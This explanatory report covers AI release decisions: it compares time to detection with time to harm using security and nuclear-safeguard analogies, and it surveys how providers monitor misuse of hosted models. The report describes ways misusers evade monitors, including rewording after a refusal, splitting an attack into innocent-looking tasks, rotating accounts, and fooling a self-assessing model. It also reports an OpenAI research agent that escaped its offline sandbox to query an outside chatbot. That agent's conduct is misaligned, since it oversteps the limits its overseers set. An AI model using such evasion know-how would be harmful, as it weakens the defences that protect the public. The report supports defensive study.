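# Time to detection and time to harm in decisions to release AI models

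## What a release decision is and why two delays matter

A release decision determines who may use an AI model, in what form and when. The developer usually makes it, although governments have begun to take part. A capable model serves dishonest users as well as honest ones. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. Before widening access, a developer has reason to ask how much damage misuse could do and whether anyone would stop it in time. Two delays affect the answer to the second question. Time to harm runs from a misuser's first use of the model for a harmful end until serious damage begins. Time to detection runs from that same first use until someone able to act recognises the misuse.

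Withholding a model as a precaution also prevents legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), who examined limits on who can use AI models and for what, warned that such limits may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Comparing time to detection with time to harm is one way to tell when a developer can reasonably release a model and correct mistakes afterwards.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems that anyone can download in full. Public debate tends to sort models into just open and closed. For misuse, the levels differ mainly in what the provider can still see, limit or withdraw.

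| Form of release | Who uses the model | What the provider can see | What the provider can limit or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | All use, if it keeps records | Everything |
| Vetted users | Selected customers or researchers | Use by people whose identity it has checked | Each person's access, and the model itself |
| Hosted public access | Anyone with an account | Requests and answers, often without a reliable identity behind them | Speed of use, kinds of answer, accounts, and the model itself |
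| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who train their own version on the provider's computers | The training examples and the later use | The customer's version, and permission to train more |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Nothing that happens on other people's computers | Future versions only |

A model can already do damage during internal use, before it is released in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, staff use the model outside its sealed test environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A model must pass a safety review before each new phase, and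 the review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

Access for vetted users has become common for the strongest models. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. OpenAI also runs two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, that offer stronger capabilities only to screened specialists. A defender-first window is the period when selected defenders have a model and the public does not yet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses a similar phrase, "defender's window", more broadly, for the brief period in which advances in AI may favour the people who protect computer systems. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes finer-grained vetting,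 in which software would sort the model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and release an answer only to a user whose verified credentials matched the category. How to verify the credentials remains an open question. Vetting can also fail because, as Solaiman noted, a provider cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or passwords.

A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, so the provider can act on misuse at two points. It can block a harmful request or answer in real time, before an answer reaches the user, and it can review stored conversations later. OpenAI does both, and 日本時事新聞 notes that an advantage of later review is that it can gather evidence across several accounts. Coverage is wide but incomplete, since OpenAI monitors "most" internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after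 security incident* (2026).

The provider of a hosted model can also replace it. The Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it with a version less prone to repeating itself, under the same name. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) documents the change. A provider could replace a model that had a dangerous fault in the same way. If customers can fine-tune the hosted model, which means training it further on new examples, their versions may behave differently from the one the provider tested. The provider does at least receive the examples and can inspect them.

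With open weights, the provider gives up nearly all of this. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the operator of a controlled model can monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire it, whereas the developer of an open model gets no information back about the many derivatives users make, and the original safety tests do not carry over to them. Running a large model at home is expensive, however. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors needed for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000. Many users of open weights therefore rent computers, and the rental company may be able to notice things the developer cannot. This safeguard is weak because smaller models run on a personal computer.

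Developers often release a model in more than one form. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model in July 2026 and published the weights later. Widening access step by step, with a decision before each step, is called staged release. A leak can widen access before the developer planned to. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and intended to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked after 12 days.

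### The delays in an everyday case

Misuse here means the deliberate use of a model to harm others. It excludes accidents and harmful actions that a model takes without being asked. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes misuse as a chain that begins when a malicious person gains access to a capability. Both delays start later, at the first harmful use.

Suppose that at nine on Monday morning a fraudster asks a hosted chatbot to write an advert for a flat he does not own, along with friendly replies to anyone who enquires. If nobody intervenes, the first would-be tenant will transfer a deposit at nine on Wednesday morning, so the time to harm is 48 hours. The provider's later review flags the account, and an employee recognises the fraud at nine on Tuesday morning, so the time to detection is 24 hours. The employee closes the account and alerts the property website, which takes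 the advert down at noon. The response time, which runs from detection until someone stops the misuse or its spread, is three hours. Detection and response together take 27 hours, so the advert comes down before the tenant pays. If the provider had reviewed conversations only once a week, the tenant would have paid before anyone detected the fraud.

A neighbour who finds the advert suspicious but tells nobody has not detected the misuse, because the definition of detection requires someone able to act. Closing the account would not have been enough, since the fraudster already had his text. The developer has to decide beforehand whether serious damage means one lost deposit or fifty. If the fraudster had been running an open-weight model on his own computer, the provider would have seen nothing, and the website, the bank or the tenant would have had to detect the misuse.

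Response can take longer than detection. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research agent, working on a training task in an environment meant to have no internet access, found a gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The model did this on its own, not through misuse, but the timings are unusually precise. Monitoring software caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI now has a control system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time people need to understand an alert and decide to give the order.

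### Judging by experience or judging beforehand

If the people responsible for a release can detect misuse and stop it before serious damage begins, they can judge the release by experience. They can give some users access, watch what happens, fix what goes wrong, and then widen or narrow access. If they can't, the first clear evidence of a mistake is the damage itself, so they have to judge the release beforehand from tests and argument.

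The argument for learning from experience is that testing has limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks that the company first gave to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The conditions made detection easier, though, because the users were few and known to the company, and none of them was trying to hide anything. Detection will take longer when misusers conceal what they are doing.

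*Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Ben_N (2026), adds that detection helps only if enforcement can still intervene. If a dangerous process takes weeks and needs visible inputs, such as orders of synthetic DNA, society has time to act. If a small group can carry it out quickly with ordinary resources, detecting it achieves little, and the remaining options are much more intrusive. The post offers reasoning but no measurements, and Ben_N presents it as a way of clarifying their own thoughts. Still, a short time to detection helps little if the response is slow or nobody has the power to respond. The post recommends guarding the physical steps first, giving defenders early access, and making restrictions stricter the harder a release is to reverse. It does not conclude that powerful models should stay unreleased.

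### GPT-2 and the comparison with software flaws

Staged release as a precaution against misuse goes back to GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI published in 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews, so it released progressively larger versions: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later described the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

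Outside partners did part of that analysis. Researchers at Cornell University measured how credible readers found the text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make the model write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In an early attempt to let experience with one stage of a release decide the next, OpenAI wrote in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan for the largest one.

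By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and released the full model. That finding is hard to judge because every stage had put weights on the internet, where the company could not watch how people used them. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It also could not reliably recognise the model's text. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If a released version turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could not recall it and could only change the next step.

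By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two master's students at Brown University published their own replication. A substitute is another model or tool that gives a misuser roughly the same capability as the released one. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what substitutes already make possible. Substitutes also limit how much time any staged release can gain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

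OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software maker first and the public later. Critics also compared the release to security practice. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that security researchers often withhold their findings for only about a month, while OpenAI was withholding its full model for several.

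In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the comparison was sound. They argued that publication helps attackers to the extent that they could not otherwise have got the knowledge and can apply it, and helps defenders to the extent that an effective fix exists and can spread easily. By these criteria, disclosing software flaws favors defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

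AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to patch than software. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be changed quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detection would solve the problem. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and even a good detector may be impractical to deploy. Catching cloned voices could require surveillance of phone calls and a great deal of computation, and it would flag some honest conversations. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

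They studied published research, including code and trained models. The provider of a hosted model can cut off a misuser without waiting for society to change its habits, an option their comparison did not cover. Their doubts apply fully to open weights.

To compare the two delays, a developer first has to define them precisely enough to measure, then estimate them separately for each kind of misuse, since a false advert and an engineered virus do their damage on very different timescales. For some kinds, other fields already keep records. Security firms track time to exploit, which runs from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack and is negative if the attack came first. They also track dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before being discovered. Outbreak surveillance and payment fraud have comparable figures. With such estimates, the developer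 can choose who gets access, then make each stage of the release longer than the delay before misuse is detected.

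## How to compare time to detection with time to harm

A release passes the comparison if time to detection plus response time is shorter than time to harm. Most mistakes come from the inputs. People measure time to detection and time to harm from different starting points, or treat an average as if every case took that long.

### The misuse chain

Dividing misuse into five successive stages (access, preparation, act, first damage and spread) makes it easier to see where time to detection and time to harm fall. A fraudster who advertises a flat he does not own, for example, goes through all five.

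| Stage | What the fraudster does | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Opens an account with a chatbot | The provider, if it checks identities |
| Preparation | Asks for the advert and the replies | The provider |
| Act | Posts the advert and answers enquiries | The property website, or a wary tenant |
| First damage | Takes the first deposit | The tenant or the bank |
| Spread | Takes more deposits, or shares his method | Banks, police and other victims |

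Time to detection and time to harm both start at the preparation stage. A provider that refuses to give a fraudster an account prevents the misuse rather than detecting it. Time to harm ends either when the first damage occurs or as the damage spreads, depending on the developer's threshold.

Someone misusing a model usually needs other things too, and these give other people a chance to notice. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of propaganda on social media, which requires accounts that look authentic. They also point out that some measures taken early help only later. If a provider keeps a database of its model's answers, or builds a hidden statistical pattern into the text, investigators may be able to trace a harmful text to its source after it has spread. Rewording the text can make the pattern undetectable.

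Once damage has begun, detection often depends on victims reporting it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts social media posts about harm from AI. The software can pick up a complaint as soon as someone posts it, but it can't detect the harm until the people affected choose to post about it.

### Where to start counting

Suppose a criminal starts using a model on day 0 to plan a theft of customer records. He enters a company's network on day 20 and copies the records on day 22. The company discovers the intrusion on day 32.

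| Starting point | Time to harm | Time to detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the model, for both | 22 days | 32 days | Ten days too late |
| Break-in, for both | 2 days | 12 days | Ten days too late |
| First use for harm, break-in for detection | 22 days | 12 days | Apparently ten days early |

The gap between time to detection and time to harm stays the same if both starting points move together, but measuring the two from different starting points can change which appears shorter. This mistake is easy to make because the two figures come from different records. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, studied the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security breaches that counts time to discovery from when an intruder first compromises a system. Comparing that figure with a time to harm that includes weeks of preparation makes defenders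 seem faster than they are.

Another drawback of counting from the break-in, for a release decision, is that it leaves out earlier detections. If the provider's review had flagged the criminal on day 5, it would have detected him 15 days before the break-in, but records that begin with the break-in would omit this success. The ratio of time to detection to time to harm is also unreliable, because it depends on the starting point. In the example, detection takes about one and a half times as long as harm when counted from first use and six times as long when counted from the break-in, although the difference is ten days in both cases.

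The timing of an alarm matters as much as whether there is one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scored monitors in two ways. The first counted an alarm at any point, and the second counted only an alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Monitors that scored well the first way did poorly the second way on one kind of misuse.

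### The rule and its earlier forms

With D for time to detection, R for response time and H for time to harm, the rule is:

D + R < H

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sets out the sequence as detect, understand, decide and intervene. R covers the last three steps, so it includes more than the time taken to stop the misuse. An automatic limit can shorten R considerably by acting on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem.

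Computer security has had the same rule since Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998). Winn Schwartau called the time for which a barrier holds an attacker back its protection time, P, and counted a system as secure if P > D + R. In a later article, Schwartau applied the rule to a jewellery shop. The window gives no protection, since one blow of a hammer breaks it. The sensors react within a second, and the police take at least two minutes to arrive. With P at zero the rule cannot hold, and D + R becomes what he called exposure, here 121 seconds in which the robbers can take what they like. (His own breakdown of the police response runs from two minutes to five, so 121 seconds is the best case for the shop.)

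Schwartau argued that people who defend networks should also set P at zero, because nobody can measure how long software defences will hold, and then ask how much damage an intruder could do during the exposure. In his example, detection takes ten seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a computer takes five and fixing the problem takes two, so the network is exposed for nine minutes and ten seconds. A developer with no reliable estimate of time to harm can likewise ask how much damage could be done during the exposure. Schwartau thought people most often overlooked reaction. He wrote that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, about the time from Friday evening to Monday morning.

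Guards at nuclear sites use a rearranged form of the rule. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, calls it a principle of timely detection. The response must take less time than the intruder still needs after the first detection, or R < H − D. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's route where this holds.

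*Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, training material from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has a worked example in which a theft takes 130 seconds in six steps and the guards need 50 seconds to respond. An alarm at the end of the second step, after 55 seconds, leaves 75 seconds, so the guards arrive 25 seconds before the theft is complete. An alarm at the end of the third step leaves 50 seconds, so they arrive just as the thieves finish. From the fourth step onwards, any alarm comes too late, however reliable it is.

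The scoring method in the same material follows from this. Analysts rate each step by its weakest element, such as the chance of noticing the intruder or of reaching him in time. They then rate the whole route by its best step, because one good opportunity is enough to stop the theft if it comes early enough. Late opportunities can't stop it, however many there are. Similarly, a provider that adds monitoring after the critical detection point may learn something for next time but won't prevent the current harm.

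Slowing an intruder helps the guards only after the first point of detection. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, starts its timeline there, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) still lists "delay after detection" as a principle. A fence outside the first sensor delays the alarm and the theft equally, so it gives the guards no extra time to respond. This applies only partly to hosted models. If a provider reviews conversations every Monday, the time of detection depends on the review date, not on how far the misuser has got, so anything that slows him down before Monday gives the provider more time.

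### Inspection intervals at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civilian nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. It bases inspection frequency on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of its glossary gives the following estimates and goals.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
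|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The estimates assume that a state has every facility in place, has tested the processes and has already built the other parts of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. The IAEA also uses "detection time" differently from the way a developer would, to mean a deadline for detecting a diversion rather than how quickly inspectors actually detect one. The 2001 edition defines it as the longest time that may pass before inspectors detect a diversion, and the 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available.

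Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, objected that a one-month detection goal is too long for material that a state can convert in 7 to 10 days. He accepted the conversion estimate, since by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thought that neither period left any time for a response, because diplomatic pressure takes longer than a month and even the agency's report to its own board and then to the UN Security Council would take too long. In the rule's terms, the IAEA had compared D with H and left out R. Cochran added that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

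The United States tried to write R into law in 1978. A provision in the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* requires officials deciding whether to let a new facility reprocess certain nuclear material to consider above all whether the United States would receive "timely warning" of a diversion "well in advance" of when a state could make a bomb. The provision sets no number of days and leaves the decision to the officials' judgement. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes what happened to the standard between 1978 and 1996 as "systematic dismantling".

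### How much harm a delay allows

The rule gives only a yes or no answer. When the answer is no, the developer also needs to know how much damage the delay would allow, which depends on how the harm grows. Suppose detection and response together take 30 days, and the developer is deciding whether to pay for improvements that would cut this to 15.

| How the harm grows | Total after 15 days | Total after 30 days |
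|---|---|---|
| Steadily, by one unit a day | 15 | 30 |
| From one unit, doubling every three days | 32 | 1,024 |
| All at once, on day one | Complete | Complete |

Harm that starts at one unit and doubles every three days reaches 1,024 units after 30 days and 32 units after 15 days. Halving the delay from 30 days to 15 therefore prevents 97% of the doubling harm, half of the steady harm and none of the harm that is complete on day one. Even cutting the delay from 30 days to 27 prevents 512 units of doubling harm, whereas cutting it to 15 days prevents only 15 units of steady harm.

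When harm happens all at once, the developer should invest in preventing the act, by limiting access or blocking requests in real time, or in helping victims recover, rather than in faster detection.

The harm that does more damage early on may not be the worse one. After a week, the doubling harm has reached about five units and the steady harm seven, but the doubling harm overtakes for good at around day ten. If serious damage means 20 units, the doubling harm reaches it on day 13 and the steady harm on day 20. Detection after 15 days would therefore be soon enough for the steady harm but too late for the doubling harm.

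These totals assume that the response stops all further harm at once. Closing an account may not do this if other people have already copied the misuser's method. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that stopping the source can also leave earlier consequences in place. However, the doubling curve exaggerates the harm from very long delays, because harm can't keep doubling forever. A fraud, for example, eventually runs out of victims.

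### Why averages mislead

Comparing averages can hide cases where harm comes before the response. Suppose detection and response take 14 days on average, and harm takes 30. The average margin is 16 days, but in some cases harm comes unusually early or detection unusually late.

A simple way to allow for this is to treat both times as exponential, which means that the chance of the event on any given day stays the same however long people have already waited. Detection and response then finish at a rate of 1/14 a day and harm begins at a rate of 1/30 a day. If the two times are independent, the probability that harm comes first is its share of the combined rate:

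(1/30) ÷ (1/30 + 1/14) = 14 ÷ (14 + 30) ≈ 0.32

Harm comes first in about 32% of cases, even though it takes more than twice as long on average as detection and response. To reduce that share to 5%, the developer would have to cut the average time for detection and response from 14 days to about 1.6 days.

How often harm comes first depends heavily on how the times vary. If harm always took 30 days and only detection and response varied, harm would come first in 12% of cases. If detection and response always took 14 days and only harm varied, it would come first in 37%. With no variation, it would never come first. In this example, unusually quick attacks contribute more to harm coming first than unusually slow detection and response.

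The exponential form is used for convenience, and it is doubtful that the two times are independent. A skilled misuser may be both quick and hard to detect, which would raise the figure above 32%. The figure would be lower if quick misuse is also easy to notice.

Actual discovery times vary widely too. Farhang and Grossklags had exact discovery times for 150 security incidents. The average was 198 days, but defenders discovered 72% of the incidents sooner than that and 23% within 20 days. The longest took six years, though the researchers suspected that its recorded date was wrong. Without it, the average would be about 185 days.

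Designers of physical barriers have faced the same problem. *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* criticises the traditional practice of adding up a single time estimate for each task with little regard to uncertainty. Designers then often replaced these estimates with worst-case times, which led to very expensive systems. An AI developer can avoid both errors by estimating the share of cases in which harm would come before detection, and deciding beforehand what share is acceptable.

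### How the comparison can fail

Records of detection contain only the cases that someone detected. Farhang and Grossklags began with 1,795 incidents of hacking or malicious software, all of them already public, and found an exact discovery time for only 150. If a provider detects 60 of 100 cases of misuse after an average of ten days and never detects the other 40, its records will show an average of ten days. Records from a new model make detection look even faster, because 30 days after release no recorded detection can have taken longer than 30 days.

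A developer should therefore state how much misuse it expects to detect as well as how fast. The IAEA does this for its accounting checks, where a "high" probability of detection means 90% and a "low" one 20%. To estimate such a percentage, a developer needs a known number of cases, such as attempts staged by testers. ORNL lists performance tests among the ways to rate detection. Speed and coverage can conflict, since a quick check may miss what a thorough one would find. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported wide disagreement about how much effort should go into each.

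Even good monitoring detects problems only in the places it covers. IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on facilities that states had declared. The agency changed its approach in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations. Meeting every timeliness goal at the declared facilities would not have revealed them. Similarly, a provider's records don't show misuse of someone else's model.

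A prompt warning can still arrive when nobody is able to act on it. Farhang and Grossklags recount that in February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked his own plane and told ground control he had done so. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not operate before eight on weekdays. A provider that monitors its systems all night has a similar problem if the only person allowed to suspend a customer is asleep. Schwartau proposed agreeing in advance how staff may react to each kind of alarm, so that they can act first and call management afterwards.

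Misusers also change their behavior when they know they are being watched. In Schwartau's example, the robbers expect the police within two minutes, so they plan to be gone by then. Suppose that misusers who learn of a provider's monitoring cut the average time to harm from 30 days to 10. If detection and response still take 14 days on average, harm comes first in 58% of cases instead of 32%. If misusers also hide well enough to double the average time for detection and response, the figure rises to 74%. Delays measured before misusers knew about the monitoring therefore probably understate the risk that harm comes first.

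The IAEA assumes that a state diverting material would also try to hide the diversion, for example by falsifying records or borrowing material from another site while inspectors visit. Concealment may begin before the diversion. A state can also remove small amounts over a long period instead of a large amount at once.

Knowing that they are monitored deters some people from misusing a model. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states, though it calls the effect essentially impossible to quantify. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) examines the possibility that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he also fears consequences that outweigh his gains. By that reasoning, quick detection would do little to deter someone who expects only to lose an account he can replace in minutes.

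Unpredictable checks make it harder for misusers to plan around monitoring. Cochran describes inspections of uranium enrichment plants that included an element of surprise, to deter illicit production between scheduled visits. If a provider reviews accounts on the first of every month, a misuser who starts on the second has almost a month before the next review. If the date varies unpredictably, the next review could come within a day.

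## How quickly a provider detects misuse of a model it hosts

A provider can notice misuse of a hosted model at several points, from when a request arrives to when an outsider reports the consequences, sometimes long afterwards. In the quick checks, the provider examines one request or answer at a time, and much misuse looks innocent when viewed that way. Slower checks can connect related requests and answers, but by then the misuser already has the answers. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other providers may detect misuse faster or more slowly.

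### Refusal and real-time blocking

The fastest check is the model's own refusal, which leaves no delay because the misuser gets no answer to use. However, it depends on the model's judgement, which varies widely between models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

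A refusal leads to detection only if someone who can act learns of it. Otherwise, the person can ask again. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, the operator responded to a refusal by softening the wording and continuing. One operator was building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia, and kept building it after Claude had identified a document as political defamation.

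Real-time blocking uses a classifier, a program trained to separate harmful text from harmless text, to check requests and answers before the user receives anything. Because it runs on so much traffic, the classifier has to be fast and use little computing power. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one that works from a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it writes, so no second language model has to read the text. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful pieces of test sessions, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%. With 64 people using the model at once, the classifier reduced output speed by only 0.6%, although it needed an extra processor. The sessions came from automated attack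 simulations and outside suppliers, so real misusers may be harder to detect.

A monitor that depends on the model's internal state may also share the model's mistakes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) tested 38 such monitors on 15 open models. According to the paper, the internal signals combine the model's judgement of the request with its plan for the reply. When the researchers separated the two, monitors that tracked only the judgement caught no more reworded harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did at the same false-alarm rate. The monitors that did better were picking up the model's own behaviour early, so they couldn't check it independently. This doesn't contradict the result of Alfano and colleagues, who studied agents carrying out tasks and compared their classifier with a text monitor, not with refusals. But it is unclear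 how often their classifier would detect misuse after someone had persuaded the model to help.

False alarms limit how strict real-time blocking can be, because each one interrupts an honest user. A 5% limit on false alarms allows up to 50,000 interruptions in a million harmless sessions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" led the filters on Claude Fable 5 to trigger a downgrade. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. On the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cyberattacks and accepted that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses.

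A classifier also misses any misuse in traffic it doesn't run on. Anthropic's filter reacts within seconds on most traffic, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the company's disclosure, puts the gap at eleven months. Staff who later read a small selection of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. But the company also concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

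### Assessment straight after an answer

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess each conversation immediately after answering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It adds a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little computation because the processed conversation is still in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few words.

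The researchers compared these assessments on Claude Fable 5 with the output of a stronger classifier. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The 78% measures agreement with another, stronger classifier, not the share of all misuse caught. Suppose 1,000 conversations involve misuse and the stronger classifier flags 600 of them. Self-assessment then flags 468 of those 600. If it flags none of the other 400, it has caught 47% of the misuse, but if it flags 200 of them, it has caught 67%. The published result is consistent with both cases. Self-assessment probably catches some misuse that other methods miss, since Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that nothing else had identified. Some of its "false positives" may therefore be real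 misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

Real misuse is rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 that the stronger classifier would flag. Self-assessment flags 780 of these and, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 9,990 of the rest, so only about 7% of its 10,770 flags are correct. One reviewer spending two minutes on each flag would need 359 hours, or about 45 working days. The reviewer could therefore take weeks to recognise misuse that was flagged within seconds. The priority score shortens this delay for the worst cases because reviewers can start with them.

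If a provider assesses an answer only after the model has given it, the provider can't withhold that answer. When a misuser needs only one answer, the provider can still close the account and warn others. When misuse takes longer, the provider has more chance to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives two examples from a real campaign. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and in the other it spent two to six hours extracting data. An alarm during the first hour could stop such a theft if the provider acted on it at once.

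Long campaigns also give self-assessment repeated chances to catch misuse. If it had a 22% chance of missing each suspicious conversation, independently of the others, it would miss three in a row only about 1% of the time. The misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because a misuser who finds wording that evades detection will probably reuse it.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on a model to report on itself. A separate classifier may understand less, but the misuser has not been talking to it. A prompt that persuades Claude to cooperate may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. The misuse found by self-assessment since June weakens this objection but does not remove it, because it includes only cases that Claude recognised. O'Shei recommends keeping both self-assessment and fixed controls that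 the model cannot bypass by argument.

### Later review across conversations and accounts

Some misuse becomes visible only when a reviewer sees many conversations together. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies and divided the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but the deception had by then worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign.

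*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes one way to review at this scale. Software summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can look for patterns without reading every record. The researchers developed the method after Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and they called it early research. Summaries can omit details that would have revealed misuse.

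How long later review takes to detect misuse depends on how often the provider runs it and how much activity is needed to show a pattern. If a pattern takes two weeks to form and the provider checks once a week, detection comes two to three weeks after the first misuse, even with perfect software. Misusers can lengthen the delay by spreading their work across accounts, which the provider then has to link. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce false news. Others used keys stolen from paying customers, so the provider had to distinguish their requests from the customers' own.

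Later review can also make real-time blocking stricter for some users. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, then remove those filters after a period with few or no violations.

### Human investigation and outside tips

Software can raise an alarm, but people usually decide what it means and who else is involved. Anthropic's investigators needed ten days to map the espionage campaign, and they banned accounts as they found them. The ten days were therefore mostly response time, and some of the attackers' accounts may have kept working during that period. Investigators may also overlook misuse that triggers no alarm.

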